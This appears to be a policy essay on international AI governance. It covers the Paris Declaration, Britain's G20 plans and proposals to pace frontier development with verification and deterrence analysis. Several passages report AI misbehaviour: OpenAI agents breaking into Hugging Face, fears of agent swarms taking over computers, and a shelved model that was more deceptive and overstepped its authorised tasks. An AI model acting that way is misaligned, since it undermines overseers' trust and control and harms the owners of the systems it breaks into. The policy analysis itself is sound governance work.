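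The middle powers have more influence than you would expect from the AI models they build. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines and materials that advanced chip factories need, and both governments have used export controls alongside the United States. Together, the middle powers are also a large market. But a country that threatens to shut out an American model may hurt its own defenders before it hurts the developer.

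### The Paris Declaration on safety and security

France brought nine governments and nine companies together on 9 November 2026. The French presidency (Élysée) published the resulting text that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The nine countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, India, South Korea and the EU itself are absent, as are Google, Meta, Nvidia and every Chinese developer.

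The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and keep them in a shared public collection.
- Everyone involved in AI will be accountable according to their role, and developers will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent experts checking.
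- Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious cyber and control incidents and set up rapid alerts.

Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their models during training and internal use as well as after release. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders.

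*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is right, since the declaration sets no deadline, threshold or penalty. On incidents, the signatories committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Their promise to follow national safety standards is also weak in a country like Britain, which has no AI law to set them.

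Even so, the declaration is more useful than Bletchley in one respect, because in a year anyone will be able to check whether the shared collection of test results exists and whether the results are comparable. The nine governments also got three leading American companies to sign, although the US government did not. Those companies can keep most of the promises on their own, but they can't agree to share anything the US government has classified or forbidden them to export.

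A rival small group formed a week later. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. This group includes more of the countries that matter for chips and data centres than the Paris group does, but its declaration aims to protect technology from outsiders, not to make the models safe. Japan and Britain belong to both groups and could carry ideas between them.

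### Can Britain get a Manchester Compact?

Prime Minister Andy Burnham began seeking a wider deal in September. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that he would offer Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November the plan was given a name and four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

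The timetable is short. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month, and Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office has also offered other countries the institute's expertise in testing models. That could help countries that want to take part in the Compact but have nobody who can judge whether a developer is complying with it.

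The G20 is an attractive forum for an agreement because it includes the United States, China, the EU, India and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so any of them can block wording it opposes. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026), Krasodomski concludes that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China.

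Three months before Burnham announced the Compact, both powers signed a statement that governing technology is a national matter. Britain could make some of its guardrails consistent with that statement. AISI and its counterparts could carry out independent checks without a new world body, and G20 ministers have already endorsed measurement science for AI. Countries could report incidents voluntarily in a common format. But the more Britain does to avoid an American veto, the more the Compact will resemble the voluntary texts of Bletchley and Delhi.

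All the G20 leaders could endorse the principle that people must keep control of AI, and a smaller group could sign an annex that imposes duties. Governments did roughly this at Bletchley, where only some of the declaration's signatories joined the testing plan. The annex would have little effect unless the United States signed it.

Britain's strength as a broker is that AISI is respected in both Washington and Brussels, according to CEPA, an American think tank. An expert CEPA interviewed could imagine AISI's warnings going to China in a case such as a model that helps to build a biological weapon. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law. It is therefore asking other countries to accept independent checks that it can't yet require at home, where Anthropic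 declined one in September. A British law that gave AISI a right to test would make the request more convincing.

### How nuclear suppliers formed a club

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent for agreement among a few suppliers. In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. By early 1976 they had agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports, such as international inspections and a promise from the buyer not to use the exports to make nuclear explosives.

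Cold War rivals agreed in less than two years, largely because the group had only seven members and each already controlled its own exports. The group had no treaty and no enforcement body, so each government applied the guidelines through national law. Most frontier AI measures would also have to work this way at first.

Its later history is less encouraging. After publishing the guidelines in 1978, the group did not meet again until 1991. By then Iraq had bought much of the equipment for a secret weapons programme from companies in member countries, because the guidelines didn't cover goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. China joined in 2004 and went on to supply more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an older deal covered them. In 2008 the group exempted India from a central rule after heavy American pressure. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, working outside the group, sold enrichment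 technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The group now has 48 members and still decides by consensus. China and several other members have held up India's application to join since 2016. The group gained wider coverage as it grew but lost some of the speed that had made it useful.

Countries could form a similar club for advanced chips and the machines that make them, which come from a handful of places. Taiwan would have to take part, because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. But neither the UN nor the G20 includes Taiwan, and China would object to treating it as a state. A suppliers' club for models would be much weaker, because models, unlike reactors, can be shared over the internet, and Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish the weights of models that are only months behind the frontier.

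### Countries that bear the risk without building the models

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a suppliers' club would leave them out. Suppose a new model brings its home country $10 billion in profit and causes $1 billion of expected harm in each of 20 countries, including the home country. The world loses $10 billion overall. If only the United States and China decide, they weigh $10 billion of profit against $2 billion of harm and approve the release.

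The other 18 countries therefore have a fair claim to a say, and there are practical reasons to give them one. A reseller in any country with an internet connection can get around customer checks. Kenyan testers can find failures in Kiswahili that an American company would miss. Staff at a hospital in Sierra Leone may be the first to notice an attack, so someone there needs to know whom to call.

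Adding members need not add vetoes, because countries can have a voice without one. They could comment on draft standards, receive alerts, ask for an explanation when a model harms their people, and join the full group once they meet its conditions. Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding countries that join with access to AI and technical help. That would be fairer than asking poor countries to enforce rules they didn't write, for models they can't afford.

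Hosts can also exclude members. President Trump said in November 2025 that South Africa, a G20 member, would not be invited to the Miami summit. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists Poland, a non-member, among the delegations at Chapel Hill, but not South Africa. Because participation can change with the host, the G20 is a poor permanent forum for duties that are meant to last.

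### A coalition of the willing, or the two powers first?

A coalition of willing countries can start now. The Paris group doesn't need American or Chinese permission to compare test results, name emergency contacts or agree on one form for incident reports. If the EU joined, the coalition could also use market access to influence foreign developers. But it can't order a developer in California or Beijing to stop, and a company that finds the coalition's demands too expensive may release its best models elsewhere.

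An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 82% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count, and nearly all the developers near the frontier. Other countries would have good reason to join, since most of them buy chips or models from one of the two. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises, in the rest of its title, against ruling it out. The article appeared before the two leaders' September meeting, when fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. They have since agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which is some progress but far short of common safety rules.

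The best precedent for the second route is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished it in Moscow in under two weeks, after years of failed talks on a broader ban. Most countries followed the great powers' lead, and more than 100 had signed by the time the treaty took effect that October. France and China refused because they were determined to catch up. China tested its first bomb a year later and went on testing above ground until 1980.

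A deal between two powers might also serve their own interests better than everyone else's. They could agree to share warnings with each other but not with other countries, or use safety rules to keep new competitors out. The rest of the world would be in a stronger position if it had already agreed on what to ask for.

The two routes are compatible, and the most sensible order is for the coalition to begin with tests and warnings while leaving its standards open for the United States or China to adopt. For limits on development, however, those two countries would have to agree first or join at the start, because a coalition without them would have too little frontier development to limit.

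Both routes may produce little without a crisis. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation and that the politics and economics of AI make coordination nearly impossible at present. It advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to turn it into global action. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to adopt a convention on warning one another of nuclear accidents. They could move faster after an AI disaster if a small group had already drafted and tested an agreement.

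## Could countries jointly limit or slow frontier development, and check that the limits are kept?

Countries could agree to slow frontier development, and they could check some limits today. A data centre big enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. Telling what its chips are doing is much harder than finding it, and several of the newest proposals would limit what chips are used for.

Supporters of a slowdown usually call it "pacing". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to mean controlling when developers in one or many countries build AI above a given capability level. They wrote for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants it slowed.

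### Preparing to slow down

The mildest proposal limits almost nothing. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set out safeguards for the time when AI agents do much of the work of building AI. The safeguards came from a two-day workshop of 20 people, and several contributors work at Chinese institutions, including Fudan and Tsinghua universities. They chose two thresholds:

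- **Automated research.** A company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then it should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to notice agents using computing power for something nobody authorised.
- **Rapid self-improvement.** Agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. By then developers should quickly tell their home governments about new catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft by people or AI systems.

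The automation threshold may be close. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. If AI agents caused that doubling, losing them would halve the rate, which would probably slow Anthropic at least as much as losing half its staff. But Clymer and colleagues meant both thresholds as aids to discussion, so nobody has to stop at either.

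In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

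The letter is notable because many of the signatories would have to slow their own work. Signing it also committed them to fairly little, since the letter sets no limit and they ask a government to do the difficult part.

### Waiting periods, thresholds and caps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. The essay proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits among democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

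In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Its most distinctive idea, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is a waiting period. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. For example, if a company finished a model on 1 March and the wait was 90 days, its researchers could use only older models to build the next one until 30 May, though they could still test the new model. The government could also block a model's release, or its training or use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

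In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going on. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or what counts as passing.

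OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for US-led international standards. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, which is in tension with that call. OpenAI says it wants people to stay part of the self-improvement loop, and a limit on automated research would test its commitment to that.

Microsoft would let people continue directing AI-assisted research, but would tighten the limits as the AI works more independently. It wants legislatures to grant emergency powers in advance. A government could begin by demanding information or tests, and eventually restrict a developer's access to computing power or allow stronger public control.

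*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes that from January 2027 each company use no more than 15% of its computing power to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company that would otherwise use 64% for this purpose moves most of that share to serving customers and to safety work.

### Treaties, chip controls and a single project

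Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would require audits of a developer's models, security and management above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The existing Network is far from this, since its joint tests aren't tied to any decision and China isn't a member.

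A review of earlier proposals found starting thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. At an example price of $14 million for 10^25 operations, 10^21 would cost about $1,400, so a treaty with the lowest threshold would apply to university students as well as to companies like OpenAI.

Belfield proposes four institutions that rely on controlling access to chips: national rules for frontier training, an international agency to monitor those rules, a "Secure Chips Agreement", and a joint project run by the United States and its allies. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

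The strictest proposals would ban frontier development or allow it in only one place. One plan described by Scholefield and colleagues would create a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only body allowed to train models using more than 10^24 operations. Another would have a joint laboratory for training above 10^23 operations and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5 is more than twice that upper limit, so this ban would now stop companies from training models like ones they have already sold.

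| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Agents automate most research, or could quickly reach catastrophic abilities | None, only safeguards | Nobody |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not set | None yet, only tools for a later slowdown | Not set |
| Amodei | A much stronger new model | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next | A government agency |
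| OpenAI | A series of thresholds, not yet set | No further progress without adequate safeguards | Developers, under shared rules |
| Microsoft | Growing autonomy, capability and risk | Graduated, up to restricted computing power | Governments |
| Larsen and Dean | A start date of January 2027 | 15% of compute for capabilities research | Not set, but auditors check the figures |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Compute threshold | A pause if the risk is unacceptable | A network of safety institutes |
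| Belfield | Compute threshold | No unapproved training, no chips for uncertified countries | Regulators, an international agency and chip exporters |
| Ban or single project | Compute or risk threshold | No frontier development, or only in one laboratory | An international body |

These proposals differ most in who decides whether development can go ahead. Under the milder ones, each developer still decides for itself. The stricter ones would require the United States and China to accept an outside body's decision, which neither government has offered to do.

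### What companies have done alone

Anthropic has begun to follow the plan of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

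In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company has also said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

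These decisions are better evidence of restraint than the launch of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with added safeguards rather than holding it back. But nobody outside the two companies could have made them wait, and either can still change its mind.

### Why does one company's delay buy so little?

Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the company delayed one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving algorithms, and will start the postponed run with better methods than they would have had in October.

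If one company pauses alone, it delays a dangerous capability only until a competitor reaches it. Suppose company A would reach the capability on 1 June and company B on 1 July. If A waits six weeks, the capability appears on 1 July instead, so the world gains 30 days and A loses its lead. If B were only three days behind, the world would gain three days.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay may cost Anthropic a lot of business and still do little for anyone's safety, which is a strong argument for companies to slow down together.

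Countries could agree on a waiting period before each improved model is used. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

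A 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would gain about a year, which they think is probably still too little. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) prefer combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

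All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or from its model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. They are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

### How could anyone check?

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, their inspectors would have to find the large computing sites, confirm what is in them, and work out what the chips are doing.

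Each government would declare every data centre above an agreed size, listing its owner, number of chips and power supply. This is feasible now because companies know what they own. An American executive order, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report large data centres and frontier training runs.

**Confirming the list.** Electricity is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling. A run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days and draw 140 megawatts. A site like that needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. But power use can't show whether the site is training a model or answering customers' questions.

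Chip records would help to find undeclared sites. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number, recording every sale in a registry, and sending auditors to check that randomly chosen chips are where they should be. Manufacturers could start with new chips fairly soon, but the registry would miss chips that companies had already bought or smuggled. Inspectors also have the skills today to visit a site and count the machines, but they don't have permission to do so.

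Under the plan described on Dean and Larsen's project website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Each company would log its jobs, recording how many chip-hours each one took, who ran it, and which model and data it used. The auditor would compare the logs with the chips the company owns and look for hours that are missing or wrongly labelled.

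Cooperative companies could start keeping such logs now. But Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% for research could be using 21%, or 40% more than the agreement allows.

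It is also hard to label chip use as either training or serving customers. When a model answers questions during reinforcement learning, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. And a company can train on the answers it gives customers. Auditors therefore need to see what happens to a model's outputs as well as which chips produced them.

A waiting period would need the same checks. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could get round nearly any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. For example, it could promise not to use its new model for research, then do so in a data centre the auditors didn't know about.

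Checks between rival states are the least developed, because neither side will hand over logs full of trade and military secrets. Belfield describes one alternative, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is working on. Belfield also discusses building location tracking and other checks into the chips, but these would have to withstand tampering by an owner who has years to attempt it.

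Countries can gather some of the evidence that limits are being kept without permission, through satellite images and spying. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer based on academic papers, covers methods that one country can use alone and methods that need both, and combines them in a scenario that starts after a frightening incident. So the two governments could probably verify today an agreement not to build giant new data centres, but not yet a 15% cap on each other's research.

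### Efficient algorithms and small sites

Checks on large sites lose some of their value as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, after two years the developer in the example could train an equally capable model in the same 29 days with about 2,800 chips, drawing 3.9 megawatts instead of 140. If the chips were spread over ten buildings, each building would draw about 390 kilowatts for them, roughly what a large supermarket uses.

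Splitting the work between buildings slows it down, because the chips must keep exchanging results and the links between buildings are slower than those inside one. Advances in distributed training would reduce this slowdown, and Belfield lists them, alongside better algorithms, as a threat to the whole scheme.

But secretly copying a two-year-old model would not put a country in the lead. To get ahead, it would also need computing power for thousands of experiments, and a leading developer's total computing use is much harder to hide than a single training run. Checks on chips and electricity use are therefore better suited to stopping a secret attempt to take the lead than to stopping everyone else from gaining an existing ability. To stop that spread, an agreement would have to lower its size limit repeatedly, until inspectors had to visit ordinary office buildings.

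### When does it pay to keep the deal?

An agreement can survive some cheating if cheats expect to lose by it. Suppose a country gains 10 points if it cheats without being caught and loses 30 if it is caught. Keeping the deal scores 0. If p is the chance of detection, the average result of cheating is:

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 30 = 10 − 40p

This is negative when p is above 25%, so an inspection system that misses most cheating could still be good enough. More generally, with a prize G and a penalty C, honesty pays when:

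p > G / (G + C)

A bigger prize raises the required chance of detection:

| Prize for undetected cheating | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 270 | 30 | 90% |

The central difficulty with frontier AI is the size of the prize for cheating. If a government believes that the first country to automate AI research will gain a lasting military and economic lead, even good inspections won't deter it. A larger penalty would help. With a prize of 90, a penalty of 270 brings the chance of detection needed to deter cheating back down to 25%.

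It is unclear where such a penalty would come from. Belfield proposes cutting violators off from advanced chips, but American export controls already keep many of those chips from China, so China has less to lose. Few countries could bear the consequences of punishing the United States.

As AI shortens the time a secret project needs, the same inspectors also become less likely to catch it before it is finished. If they have a 10% chance of catching it in any given month, they have a 72% chance of catching it within a year but only a 27% chance within three months.

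However, how much a country expects to gain from building a system first depends on what its government believes about the risks. A country that expects to lose control of the system sees no gain in building it first. A shared assessment of the risks could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections, by persuading both sides that they have less to gain from being first than they thought.

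### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Leading companies might welcome rules that their competitors can't afford to follow, or a slowdown that keeps them ahead.

People with different politics have made similar complaints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, sees double standards in Microsoft's proposals and writes that they look like an attempt to stop smaller rivals from catching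 up.

The details of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, even when they follow the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. A waiting period also hurts a company most if its newest model is far better than its last. Still, the motives of AI company leaders are a good reason to let governments write the thresholds and to exempt small developers, for example through a test based on how much a company spends.

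### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Slowing frontier development would delay new medicines and reduce economic growth. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A one-year delay would then mean a million more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. If the AI would save ten million lives a year, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 800.

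These reductions are small, so the argument depends on whether a delay would lower the risk at all. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these behaviors. This argument is convincing as long as companies spend the extra time on safety. People could also still use existing models under a cap on research, and in Larsen and Dean's example the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

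Many people would accept some delay. In an Associated Press and NORC survey that josefely cites, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

A more serious objection to the strictest plans is that they would concentrate power. Whoever ran the only laboratory allowed to build frontier AI would have an extraordinary advantage over everyone else, and the laboratory would be an obvious target for theft. Belfield replies that a project run by several allied governments would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. That may be true, but an American-led project would do little to reassure China. Limits that apply equally to many developers avoid concentrating power in this way, and are a better place to start.

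Even a milder plan gives officials a lot of power. Amodei would require governments to follow a well-defined procedure before blocking a model, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving governments this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

### What if China carries on?

A rival that keeps going could overtake a country that slows down. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting and then resuming from a worse position would probably be a blunder, but is more open to adjusting the speed of development. Leicht's main complaint is that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so politicians may rush into a bad version.

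*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead. The country's main advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's and would take China years to match. Its research lead is only a few months. American companies could slow their research and still run far more AI than their Chinese competitors.

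Lifland and colleagues add that limits on American developers would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and spies would find less worth stealing. These effects probably wouldn't be enough to hold back developers as capable as Moonshot AI and Z.ai indefinitely.

Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so the United States would still have a lead if it slowed down alone for two or three months, but could easily lose it over two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause American research first, to gain time and show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

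Starting with verified disclosure in the United States and a waiting period of a few months would be less risky. American companies could work out how to prove what their chips are doing before anyone asked a Chinese company to do the same.
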